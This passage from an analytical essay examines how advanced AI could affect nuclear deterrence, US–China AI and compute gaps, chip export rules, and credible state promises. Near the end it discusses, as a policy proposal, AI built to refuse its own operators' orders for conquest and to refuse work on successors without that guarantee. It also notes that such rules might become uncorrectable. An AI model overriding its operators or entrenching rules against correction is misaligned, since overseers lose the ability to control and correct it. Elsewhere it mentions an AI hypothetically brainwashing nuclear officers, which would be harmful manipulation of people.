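| 4 | 66% | 96% |

These figures assume that each interception succeeds or fails independently, but one flaw shared by all the interceptors could let all 20 warheads through. Warheads also survive in groups. Winter-Levy points out that one submarine may carry as many as 200, so an attacker that missed a single submarine might have failed completely.

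Fearon doubts that anyone could make such an attack reliable enough, or know that they had. It would depend on thousands of steps by machines and people, and nobody could rehearse the whole attack against a real opponent. If 1,000 steps all had to work and each was 99.9 per cent reliable, the plan would succeed about 37 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent sure that a step fails less than once in a thousand attempts, engineers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. They could run that many trials of a component, but not of a surprise attack. A sensible planner would add backups, but could not test those under real conditions either.

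Greater intelligence might not help with some of this. If a commander chooses between two plans by tossing a coin in private, no AI can know the result beforehand, because it doesn't have the information. In *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), a RAND paper that Fearon cites, Edward Geist and Alvin Moon look for limits of this kind in the laws of physics and in *computational complexity*, the study of how much work it takes to solve a problem. Some problems grow too quickly for any computer to solve. If each of 100 objects could be either a real launcher or a decoy, there are about 10³⁰ possible combinations, and a computer checking a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years to finish. In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Geist argued that combining the data from many sensors well enough for a disarming strike is a problem of this sort, and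 that defenders can make it harder by adding decoys.

That argument is incomplete because complexity mainly limits what an AI can work out from the information it has, not how much new information it could help people collect. A better sensor that could tell a launcher from a decoy, for example, would remove the puzzle altogether. Computers can also often find good approximate answers to problems they can't solve exactly, though that may not be enough here, because an attacker who found 95 per cent of the launchers would still face retaliation.

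An opponent can get around a perfect defence by finding another way to deliver its weapons. Fearon notes that Russian worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to Moscow's work on weapons that such defences cannot stop. A cyberattack on a rival's command network would probably disable it only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the network recovered.

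Fearon complains that arguments about superintelligence can turn into Calvinball, the game in *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. For every countermeasure he proposes, someone can imagine an AI that defeats it. He admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash the officers who control nuclear weapons, but says that nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems in such a world. His complaint is fair, but it doesn't establish the real limits of AI's abilities.

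### What a leader would have to believe

Even if an attack would probably succeed, a leader would need a very good reason to risk it. Suppose a government values permanent freedom from its rival at 100 and the destruction of several of its own cities at minus 2,000. It should attack only if the chance of complete success is above about 95 per cent. If it values the destruction at minus 10,000, the chance must be above 99 per cent.

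Nikita Lalwani, who worked on technology and national security at the White House, asked 80,000 Hours to imagine telling the president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to decide whether to believe it, and a mistake could destroy American cities. Winter-Levy adds that the United States became quite good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s. It never used that ability to attempt a disarming strike, which suggests that a temporary advantage against one part of an arsenal is not enough.

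Winter-Levy also expects states to respond to any improvement in tracking. They can jam signals, use decoys or keep their submarines close to home, where their own sensors can help protect them. He cites work by Tom Stefanick, who thinks missile submarines will probably remain a reliable deterrent for at least another 20 years. Winter-Levy and Lalwani make an exception for a fast takeoff, in which AI improves so quickly that a rival has no time to respond. Lalwani says this "could really change the calculus".

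Near certainty of success is needed only in peacetime. Suppose the same government believes that war is likely anyway, so that waiting is worth −500. An attack worth −2,000 if it fails now looks better than waiting once the chance of success exceeds about 71 per cent. Fearon thinks a premeditated first strike is unlikely, and that the greater danger is a severe crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first. In such a crisis, a modest improvement in one side's chances could matter a lot, even if it would not prompt an attack in ordinary times.

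### Whether cheap engineering could defeat deterrence

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, the AI policy researcher Pimpale (2026) argues that deterrence has lasted because overcoming it would be ruinously expensive. It is physically possible to watch the oceans continuously or put tens of thousands of interceptors into space, but governments haven't done either on the necessary scale because of the cost. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by an order of magnitude by the mid-2030s. A state with a large lead could then afford several such projects at once, while its rival still paid the old prices for countermeasures.

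The deciding factor on this account is the *cost-exchange ratio*, the amount one side must spend to cancel out a given amount of spending by the other. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the ratio favours the attacker. Pimpale imagines AI reducing the interceptor's price to $100,000, which would make the ratio favour the defender.

But that is a hundredfold reduction, and Pimpale forecasts a tenfold one, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. A much richer attacker could still win at equal prices by outspending its rival, but the rival's prices would probably fall too. Pimpale's longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. If China's AI merely halved the price of its missiles, an American interceptor would cost twice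 as much as its target.

The tenfold cost reduction would also be hard to achieve. Pimpale supports the figure with the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI did all of that work for nothing, 31 to 51 per cent of the original cost would remain. To reach a tenth, production costs would also have to fall by about two-thirds at one company and four-fifths at the other.

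Some of that could happen, because the price of a component also includes a lot of office work. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000, though its parts may be worth only a few thousand. Pimpale expects larger savings on military equipment, which involves more paperwork and requires staff with security clearances. A tenfold saving is therefore possible, but it would require much more than eliminating the cost of engineers.

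Pimpale also thinks AI could weaken the moral objection to a first strike. More accurate weapons could be much smaller, which might reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands. But lower casualties would not reassure a leader worried about the warheads that survived.

### Whether countermeasures would come in time

Pimpale estimates that a state would need two to five years to turn a sufficient AI lead into the ability to disarm a nuclear rival. The rival could use those years to build more weapons, sabotage the leader's AI or seek a treaty, though the leader would have little reason to sign one. Pimpale concedes that preserving the ability to retaliate is usually easier than building a defence. But the leader's better AI could help it answer each countermeasure before the rival had finished the next one.

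Pimpale recognises that this speed has a limit. Once AI does the thinking, a project can go no faster than people can run its experiments. If experiments take up a fifth of a project's time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project finishes five times faster. Pruet and colleagues imagine a tenfold acceleration in undersea sensing, which would be possible only if the work that AI could not speed up, such as trials at sea, now takes up at most a tenth of a project's time.

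Pruet and colleagues offer the submarine case as an illustration, not a forecast. It matters because three NATO countries and Russia rely on hidden submarines as a central part of their deterrents. The paper cites both the head of Microsoft, who wants to fit the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25, and the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who suspect that AI might slow science down by making flawed theories more useful. Pruet and colleagues think that the case for substantial acceleration is getting stronger, but that nobody can yet project how large the acceleration will be. They add that many important advances came as a surprise, so a list of known technologies may leave out the one that matters.

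A state that was close to being able to disarm its rival would also have to decide whether to let the rival know. If it showed what it could do, the rival might give in without a fight, a military version of the settlement Aschenbrenner expects. But the rival would also know what to prepare for. Secrecy would avoid that problem, but a single spy could ruin the plan. The state would also have to attack, because a secret capability can't frighten anyone into surrender.

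The last part of this process is especially dangerous because a rival could lose most of its bargaining power in a short time, even if the leader had been building its forces steadily for years. Cutting the number of warheads that would survive an attack from 400 to 40 changes little, since 40 would still be a catastrophe for the attacker, but cutting it from four to none removes the threat of nuclear retaliation. In Fearon's model of shifting power, such a sudden loss of bargaining power makes preventive war attractive.

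### A test case from cryptography

In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This bears directly on Fearon's assumption that states can keep their nuclear command systems secure. He thinks they can do so by cutting the systems off from outside networks as far as possible. For messages that still have to travel by radio, he suggests strong encryption combined with printed tables of random codes known only to the sender and receiver. He wrote that he would be surprised if there were no clever way to make such links impenetrable.

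The discovery weakens the first half of that suggestion. Cryptographers trust a method because it has survived many attempts to break it, but AI found weaknesses in the mathematics that those attempts had missed. The printed codes are much safer. If a key is truly random, as long as the message, secret and never used twice, an intercepted message gives even the most intelligent codebreaker no clue to its contents. The sender still has to distribute the codes and stop anyone from stealing them.

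Replacements for the weaker methods also exist in *post-quantum* cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. OpenAI and Anthropic say their findings do not affect the American post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. On 30 November, Anthropic had separately disclosed a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of those standards. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, experts said the attack fell far short of breaking either standard as used today.

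Installing the replacements will take much longer than finding the flaws did. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged the owners of national security systems, which include military command and control, to speed up the change. ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* gives the existing deadlines. New commercial equipment for these systems must support the newer methods from 2027, and older equipment that cannot run them must be removed by 2030. The War Department aims for 2030 for its high-impact systems and 2031 for the rest. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the agency recommends isolating and monitoring systems that owners cannot fix at once, advice close to Fearon's own.

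OpenAI and Anthropic have not named the algorithms, so the public cannot tell whether any nuclear command link depends on them. An enemy who broke the code might read or forge messages, but the country would still have its weapons. Fearon's conclusion therefore still holds, but the episode makes it depend more on timing. A countermeasure exists, as he says, but a military that took four or five years to install it might be exposed for about as long as Pimpale thinks it would take to build a first-strike capability.

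It also shows how a lead could stay hidden. The two companies told the US government and then the public, but a government that made the same discovery might have told nobody. Pruet and colleagues recall that British intelligence invented public-key cryptography, the basis of much online security, years before anyone described it in public, and kept it secret. Chinese or Russian officials reading the joint statement cannot know what else American laboratories have found.

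### When a false belief is dangerous

The technical dispute could narrow with better evidence on whether interceptors are becoming cheaper faster than missiles, how long a country behind in AI takes to copy a leader's advances, and how quickly armed forces can replace vulnerable equipment. Much of this information is secret, so governments will have to act on what they believe about their weapons, and those beliefs can do damage even if they are wrong.

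Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that the more confident a nuclear state is that it could retaliate, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. A state that fears losing its weapons might automate its early warning system, give local commanders authority to launch, or plan to fire as soon as its sensors report an attack. Horowitz expects countries that feel especially vulnerable, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted to take these steps than the United States.

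Horowitz doubts that AI will make submarines or mobile launchers easy to destroy. An attacker who locates a launcher still won't know where it will be when the weapon arrives, and tracking submarines would take an enormous number of ocean sensors. He writes about AI for particular military tasks and leaves out AGI, so his doubts may not apply to superintelligence. But his argument about confidence does not depend on AI actually making these forces easy to destroy.

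In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely indicated an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. A government that believed it had only minutes to save its weapons might eliminate a role like Petrov's. If it planned to launch on warning, and its leaders had a 1 per cent chance each year of believing a false alarm, the chance of this happening at least once in 20 years would be about 18 per cent.

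People can also be wrong about their own superiority. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect leaders to doubt an AI system's report that it has found every weapon. Horowitz describes experiments in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse on a monitoring task than people without one. Those with the aid missed events it didn't flag, and followed its advice even when other evidence showed it was wrong. A president who had relied on AI for years, and found it right nearly every time, might be less sceptical than Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect.

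Fearon proposes that states make their ability to retaliate more secure, and he thinks they can do so even against a rival with much better AI. He accepts that this could set off a dangerous arms race. Pimpale expects that race to start before anyone has built the systems that would justify it, and to bring larger arsenals, shorter decision times and threats to the other side's satellites and chip factories.

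The leading state might be unable to reassure its rival even if it wanted to. If the United States could not find China's submarines, it would say so. But it would probably make the same claim if it could find them, so China might not believe it. The United States might even prefer to leave China in doubt, since China might make concessions if it thought it had lost its deterrent. But China might instead put its missiles on hair-trigger alert, and the United States could not be sure in advance which it would do.

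## How large an AI lead could grow and how long it could last

Pimpale thinks a state would need two to five years to turn an AI lead into the ability to disarm a nuclear rival, so the lead would have to last that long. Aschenbrenner's peaceful settlement also depends on the United States being about two years ahead. In late 2026, most public estimates put the best Chinese models between two and seven months behind the best American ones. A lead of that size is unlikely to be decisive unless it grows. AI could widen the lead by speeding up AI research, or by changing economic growth so that the largest economy grows faster than the others.

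### AI that speeds up AI research

Better AI can help researchers build still better AI, and the developer that starts ahead benefits first. Its lead, usually described in months, can stay the same length while the gap in ability grows. Suppose a leading laboratory improves its models by one unit a month and a rival follows the same path six months later, so the gap is six units. If the leader then doubles its pace and the rival does the same six months later, the rival is still six months behind, but the gap has grown to 12 units. If the rival never speeds up, the gap keeps growing by one unit a month.

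Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Suppose AI's research ability takes 12 months to double for the first time. If each later doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold increase, take about four and a half years. If each takes 20 per cent longer, the same ten doublings take about 26 years. Even if AI did all the research in both cases, a few months' lead would be far more valuable in the first.

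METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying this feedback loop inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's main estimate is that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration.

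Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up in Anthropic's progress, a figure METR considers very uncertain. When METR included models from every developer, it found progress only 1.4 times as fast as before. It suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

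Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said in informal polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. But the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. People may overestimate how much the tools help them, and a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. Some of the benefit may also come later, because the best internal models were only a few months old.

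The public cannot check most of the evidence behind these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove details that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently expects that competitors could copy some of what it has learned, which would shorten its lead.

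### Growth that favours the largest economy

In an August 2025 analysis for Forethought, Tom Davidson asked whether the country leading in AI could outgrow the rest of the world combined. In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. Two economies growing at the same constant rate keep the same relative size, so an American economy eight times the size of Britain's stays eight times as large.

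Davidson thinks AGI could end this pattern because a country could use its output to make more labour. Today a government or company cannot turn its profits into more adult workers, at least not quickly. It could turn them into chips and robots, which would produce more output, which would pay for still more chips and robots. The growth rate itself would then keep rising. Davidson accepts that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth this much. He illustrates the idea with a simple equation:

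Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is time, and k is a constant. In this equation, an economy's growth rate is k times its current size. If k is 0.01 and two countries start with economies of 2 and 1, the larger at first grows at 2 per cent a year and the smaller at 1 per cent.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Larger economy's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
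| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 75% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 86% |
| 45 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 | 92% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 98% |

The larger economy takes 25 years to double the first time, but later takes only five to grow from 10 to 20. Its size in the equation becomes infinite in year 50, which is impossible, so growth would have to slow before then. The smaller economy reaches a size of 2 in year 50, which is where the larger one began. It follows the same path 50 years behind, and the gap in size widens only because the path gets steeper.

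Davidson thinks one country could end up with nearly all of the world's output only if output eventually doubled every couple of years. He finds it plausible that doubling times could ultimately fall to weeks.

The first is trade. Countries that trade freely grow more as one large economy than as separate ones, so trading blocs matter more than individual countries. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it cut itself off while everyone else kept trading, the other three-quarters would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the others.

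Davidson thinks the United States or China could reach half of world output. Britain's share rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. (If US output grew from a third of the rest of the world's to eight-thirds, its share would rise from 25 to 73 per cent.) China might reach half first if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-out. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

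But a bare majority is a weak starting point. In Davidson's equation, a bloc with two-thirds of world output would have to grow 98-fold to produce 99 per cent of the total, while a bloc with 51 per cent would have to grow about 2,400-fold. Technology might reach its limits before then.

The second objection is that no country is self-sufficient. The United States would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows before it could make advanced chips alone. Davidson doesn't think this would stop a determined leader, even though an abrupt break would be costly. The leader could loosen its ties gradually, so that its output kept growing, but more slowly than with full trade. It might not have to cut ties, because if other countries knew it could manage without them, it could insist on trade terms that preserved its lead.

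Davidson finds the third objection, the spread of technology, much stronger. Followers can copy what the leader has to discover. Japan and China both grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting existing technology. The graph OpenAI published when it announced its reasoning model o1 alone made similar systems easier for others to build. A government might keep some software secret, but Davidson thinks it unrealistic to stop foreigners from ever obtaining a phone or a robot to take apart.

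Trade in physical inputs would spread the technology further, as in the earlier example of robots built in Germany. Most of the world's factories, raw materials and workers are outside the United States, so Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen abroad, even if the United States has a big lead in AI. Foreign manufacturers might also keep most of the profit if several American companies competed to supply the AI.

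The last objection is that members of the winning bloc would fear setting a precedent for some of them to abandon the others, as described earlier. Davidson doubts that this fear would deter every bloc, and adds that the members might use AI to make binding promises not to split again.

He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a deliberate and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A small group that had seized power might attempt this, but he thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their chip export controls in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. His analysis leaves out military responses, and a country with 99 per cent of the world's output might still be unable to coerce a rival that could destroy its cities.

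A single company would find it much harder to overtake the rest of the world. Davidson imagines one that owns $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before competitors match its AI. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. If doubling took a year, which Davidson originally thought more likely soon after AGI, it would have less than $2 trillion. He later found faster doubling more plausible, because the company might have AI well beyond AGI by then.

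### Resources in space

Even a country that outgrew the rest of the world might not stay ahead. Once its technology reached physical limits, its growth would slow and others could catch up. In the example above, if the larger economy stopped growing at a size of 100, the smaller one would reach that size about 50 years later.

Davidson thinks the leader could keep other countries from catching up if it took resources that nobody yet owns. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have far more energy than everyone on Earth combined. Suppose the United States had 90 per cent of world output and claimed 90 per cent of the solar system's resources. Its share would not have risen, but other countries could no longer catch up by copying its technology, because they would lack the energy and materials to use it on the same scale.

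A country with 60 per cent of world output might also use space to increase its share. If being first mattered enough, it might take more than 90 per cent of the resources available there. Davidson leaves open whether this would happen. Other countries could see what was at stake and insist on a share while they still had some bargaining power, or the leading country might persuade them that it would respect their sovereignty.

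### How followers catch up

Copying may work less well when the leader is moving very fast. Suppose AI makes a country's technological progress 100 times faster, while foreign engineers still need six months to take apart a new product and build their own version. In those six months the leader makes 50 years of progress at the old pace, so the copy is obsolete when it appears. Human spies would also have fewer people to recruit if AI systems did all the secret research.

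But followers would have AI too, and could use it to copy the leader faster. It is usually easier to design something with a working example in hand. A follower's chances of catching up would depend on how good its own AI was. Systems six months behind might be far worse than the leader's during an explosion in AI research, but nearly as good once the easy improvements ran out. If the leader still needed years to build its new factories, the follower might catch up before they were finished.

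In *distillation*, a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that an American advantage of about 16 to 1 in training compute should put American models about 13 months ahead. The institute puts the actual lead at about six and a half months and attributes the difference to Chinese laboratories distilling American models. If that is right, stopping distillation completely would roughly double the lead. The Chinese embassy has called accusations of distillation against the developer Moonshot entirely unfounded.

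A developer can also give its model away by publishing its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run it, including a foreign army. But the hardware can be a serious obstacle. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, lists a setup with 64 or more AI chips for running it. A state that stole a secret model would also need suitable hardware to run it.

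### The gap between models in late 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index of AI progress. The strongest open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date.

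Earlier releases show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at launch in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025 and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. The comparison includes only public closed models, and Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Thezvi writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI has an internal model that is clearly better at predicting text than its best public one.

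Other estimates are mostly longer. The research group Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026, and Mozilla's figure is 4.4 months. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag of China's leading open-weight models at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. These estimates cover different models and tests, so they can differ without any of them being wrong.

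All of these estimates look backwards, which makes them a poor guide when progress is speeding up. Suppose the leader in the earlier example doubled its pace and the rival did not. After a year, the rival would reach a level the leader had passed nine months before, so a measure like Raschka's would give a lag of nine months. But the rival would need another 18 months to reach the level the leader had reached by then. If METR's finding about Anthropic holds for other American companies but not for Chinese ones, the true gap could be growing faster than the published estimates suggest.

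### Chips and the rule on remote access

China's clearest disadvantage is in computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), based partly on satellite images, estimates that a large data centre in Inner Mongolia has the capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, which are widely used AI chips. Epoch AI expects that to reach 141,000 in early 2028. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that the data centre has only 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

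Chips limit China's AI computing more than electricity does. Nvidia's latest chips are about two and a half times as efficient as Huawei's, Xataka reports, so a Chinese site using Huawei chips would do only about 40 per cent as much computing with the same power supply. Huawei is also short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as it gets at home, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028.

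But the Horinger data centre would account for less than 2 per cent of the computing power available to China. The Institute for Progress puts that total at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on the institute's study. The total includes the equivalent of about 1 million H100s that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries, and the institute expected this rented capacity to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

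Renting became popular because of a gap in American export controls. Chinese companies could not legally buy the most advanced chips, but as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, they apparently could pay to use them in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. In November 2026, BIS (2026), the bureau of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued a rule to stop this. (BIS calls the chips "super intelligence" technology, but it means hardware already on sale for today's AI.)

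The rule took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is roughly 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which is less than a hundredth of Horinger's capacity. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule can apply to chips already installed abroad if their operator later rents them to Chinese companies. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim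 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* predicts that the rule and tighter defences against distillation will increase China's lag from 3–6 months to as much as 9 months. It cites a Reuters report that the Chinese developer Zhipu has already delayed releases because it has fewer advanced chips. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, is trying to move to Huawei's chips.

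The rule would reduce China's total computing power by less than this might suggest. The Institute for Progress expected the total to reach 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027. If the rule eliminated all 2.8 million that China was due to rent, 6 million would remain, about 30 per cent more than China has now. China's leading laboratories could still suffer badly if they depend on rented Nvidia chips to train their best models. Smugglers and companies that hide their ownership may also get around the rule.

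Washington could also narrow the gap by allowing more chip sales to China. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from CFR, calculates that exports of three million Nvidia H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. ServerNews reports that since January the American government has considered applications to sell H200s to China, subject to security conditions. The size of the American lead therefore depends partly on export decisions that a president could reverse.

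### From civilian models to military power

These estimates compare commercial models on tasks such as programming and answering scientific questions, so they do not measure a military lead. METR also limits its estimate of Anthropic's progress to well-specified tasks. Tests of hacking ability come closer to military use. Heffernan reports that a joint American and British assessment found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the latest American models at cyber tasks. But a model's score on such a test does not show whether anyone could use it to shut down an air defence network they have never seen.

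A country's armed forces also might not use its best models. The leading American model in Raschka's comparison is a version of Claude, which the Pentagon can now keep out of its systems. The Chinese army can download Amazon Ergo as easily as anyone else. Even the best model would not give an army the factories, trained crews and test ranges it needs to turn a design into a working weapon. China is far behind in chips but installs more industrial robots than any other country, and that could matter more in a long war.

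American officials have also not settled how large a lead they want. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and Qian concludes from American policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". Qian thinks that people who fear losing the race treat China's ambitions as if it had already achieved them and its resources as if they were already useful capabilities, so better benchmark results do little to reassure them. If Qian is right, China has little reason to expect the United States to relax its controls at any particular lead.

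## Whether states could make binding promises

If China expects the American lead to keep growing, its safety depends partly on what the United States promises to do with that lead. The settlement Aschenbrenner hopes for relies on such a promise, as would any weaker country's protection from domination afterwards. A promise is credible if others believe the country that made it will still have an interest in keeping it. A country with a decisive strategic advantage would face weaker penalties for breaking a promise and could gain more by doing so.

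Patell and Guest examine a strategy they call *restraint*, in which the United States would keep developing powerful AI while trying to convince its rivals that it would not trample them, even if it could. They argue that this would be in the United States' own interest, because if China attacked out of fear, the war would probably be extremely damaging for the United States even if it won. They also point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability, at the expense of its ability to win a nuclear war.

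### Why a sincere promise may not be enough

A binding promise has to hold even if the government that made it becomes far stronger. Patell and Guest call this the *power shift problem*. A $1 trillion penalty would hurt any government now but might barely matter to one whose economy AI had made fifty times larger.

The *type shift problem* is that the government's own aims may change. ("Type" is the game theorist's word for preferences that others cannot observe, in this case how much the United States would want to trample its rivals.)

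Suppose China would lose 30 units from war and 100 from being trampled. In Patell and Guest's model, China then waits only if it puts the chance of trampling at 30 per cent or less. Suppose it fully trusts the current president but thinks each later administration has a 10 per cent chance of turning aggressive. Over three later administrations, the chance that at least one does so is 27 per cent, so China waits. Over four, it is 34 per cent, so China attacks now, even though the current president's promise was sincere.

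### Paying for credibility

Governments often back their words with something costly. Patell and Guest use a classification from Quek (2021), which sorts these costs by when a government pays them and whether they depend on what it does later.

A government *ties its hands* when it arranges to suffer a penalty only if it breaks its promise. A president who publicly swore to respect China's sovereignty, for example, would lose face by violating it. A government incurs a *sunk cost* at the start and cannot recover it, as when it mobilises troops in a crisis. An *instalment cost* falls due later, whatever the government does, like the upkeep of a military base in an ally's territory. A *reducible cost* comes at the start, but the government can recover some of it by acting as it said it would. A state that builds bomb shelters to show it is ready to fight recovers some of their value if war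 comes, because fewer of its people die. To show restraint, the United States would instead need a cost that it could recover by leaving other states alone.

Suppose an aggressive American government would gain 100 by trampling China, and each kind of cost is 120.

| Kind of cost | Result if it keeps the promise | Result if it breaks the promise | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | 0 | −20 | Keeps it |
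| Sunk | −120 | −20 | Breaks it |
| Instalment | −120 | −20 | Breaks it |
| Reducible | 0 | −20 | Keeps it |

Sunk and instalment costs don't make a promise binding, because the government pays them whether or not it keeps the promise. China can't even use them to tell a restrained government from an aggressive one. If a war would cost the United States 30, a restrained government would pay up to 30 to avoid it, while an aggressive one would pay up to 130, because avoiding the war also preserves its chance to gain 100. Any payment too large for the aggressive government would therefore be far too large for the restrained one.

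The other two kinds can work only if the penalty for breaking the promise exceeds the entire gain from domination. If that gain rises to 1,000, the government breaks its promise in every row. Patell and Guest doubt that public embarrassment could ever be a large enough penalty. They find reducible costs more promising, because the loss would be material and would not depend on angry voters or the opinion of countries that no longer matter.

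### Giving up the ability to dominate

The United States could instead try to make trampling impossible, which Patell and Guest call a *foreclosure guarantee*. It might build AI that cannot design superweapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks, or AI that has those abilities but refuses to use them for conquest, even when its operators ask.

Developers cannot yet build a research AI that is unable to design weapons, or one that reliably refuses to. An AI that is good at research in general will probably be able to design weapons too, unless its developers deliberately suppress that ability. Even an AI that never designed weapons could invent a sensor or a material that human engineers then put into a weapon. Banning every invention that could be used this way would give up much of the AI's value.

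The guarantee would also have to pass from each generation of AI to the next, since a system that refused to help conquer China might still help build a successor that would. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to work on any successor that lacked the same guarantee. Even if each handover had a 99 per cent chance of success, the guarantee would have only about a 60 per cent chance of surviving 50 handovers. A guarantee that did last would also be dangerous, because engineers might be unable to correct a mistake in the original rules.

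### What the United States could do now

Patell and Guest recommend combining several weaker measures that need no technical breakthrough. In one, American developers would write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the *model specification*, a document that sets out how a developer's AI should behave, and train their models to comply. A model might then refuse to plan the overthrow of a foreign government. Officials could probably find a way around the rule, but it would still be some evidence of American intentions.

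Washington could strengthen that evidence by making the rule harder to remove. It could require a public process for changing the specification, audit any version without the rule and limit the number of people who can use such a version. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests how much resistance these measures would meet, since the department would not accept a supplier's limits on two military uses.

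The US government could also restrict secrecy. It protects its most sensitive weapons in *special access programmes*, and exempts some of these from normal reporting, so that only a few members of Congress learn certain details. It could rule out that exemption for weapons developed with AI. Congress could insist on a say before any first strike, but would need to word the requirement carefully. A 2014 bill would have covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or seemed likely to last, more than a week. That wording might not cover a first strike by autonomous weapons, which could be over in an afternoon with no soldiers present. The rules on covert action also have gaps that could leave most of Congress uninformed indefinitely.

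Appointing officials with a record of restraint would help a little, although foreign governments might not notice, and the officials might change their minds once they had more power. Patell and Guest see regular diplomacy as a partial solution. Private assurances are easy to give, but repeated meetings would at least let China notice if American aims began to change.

### Deposits, shields and automatic penalties

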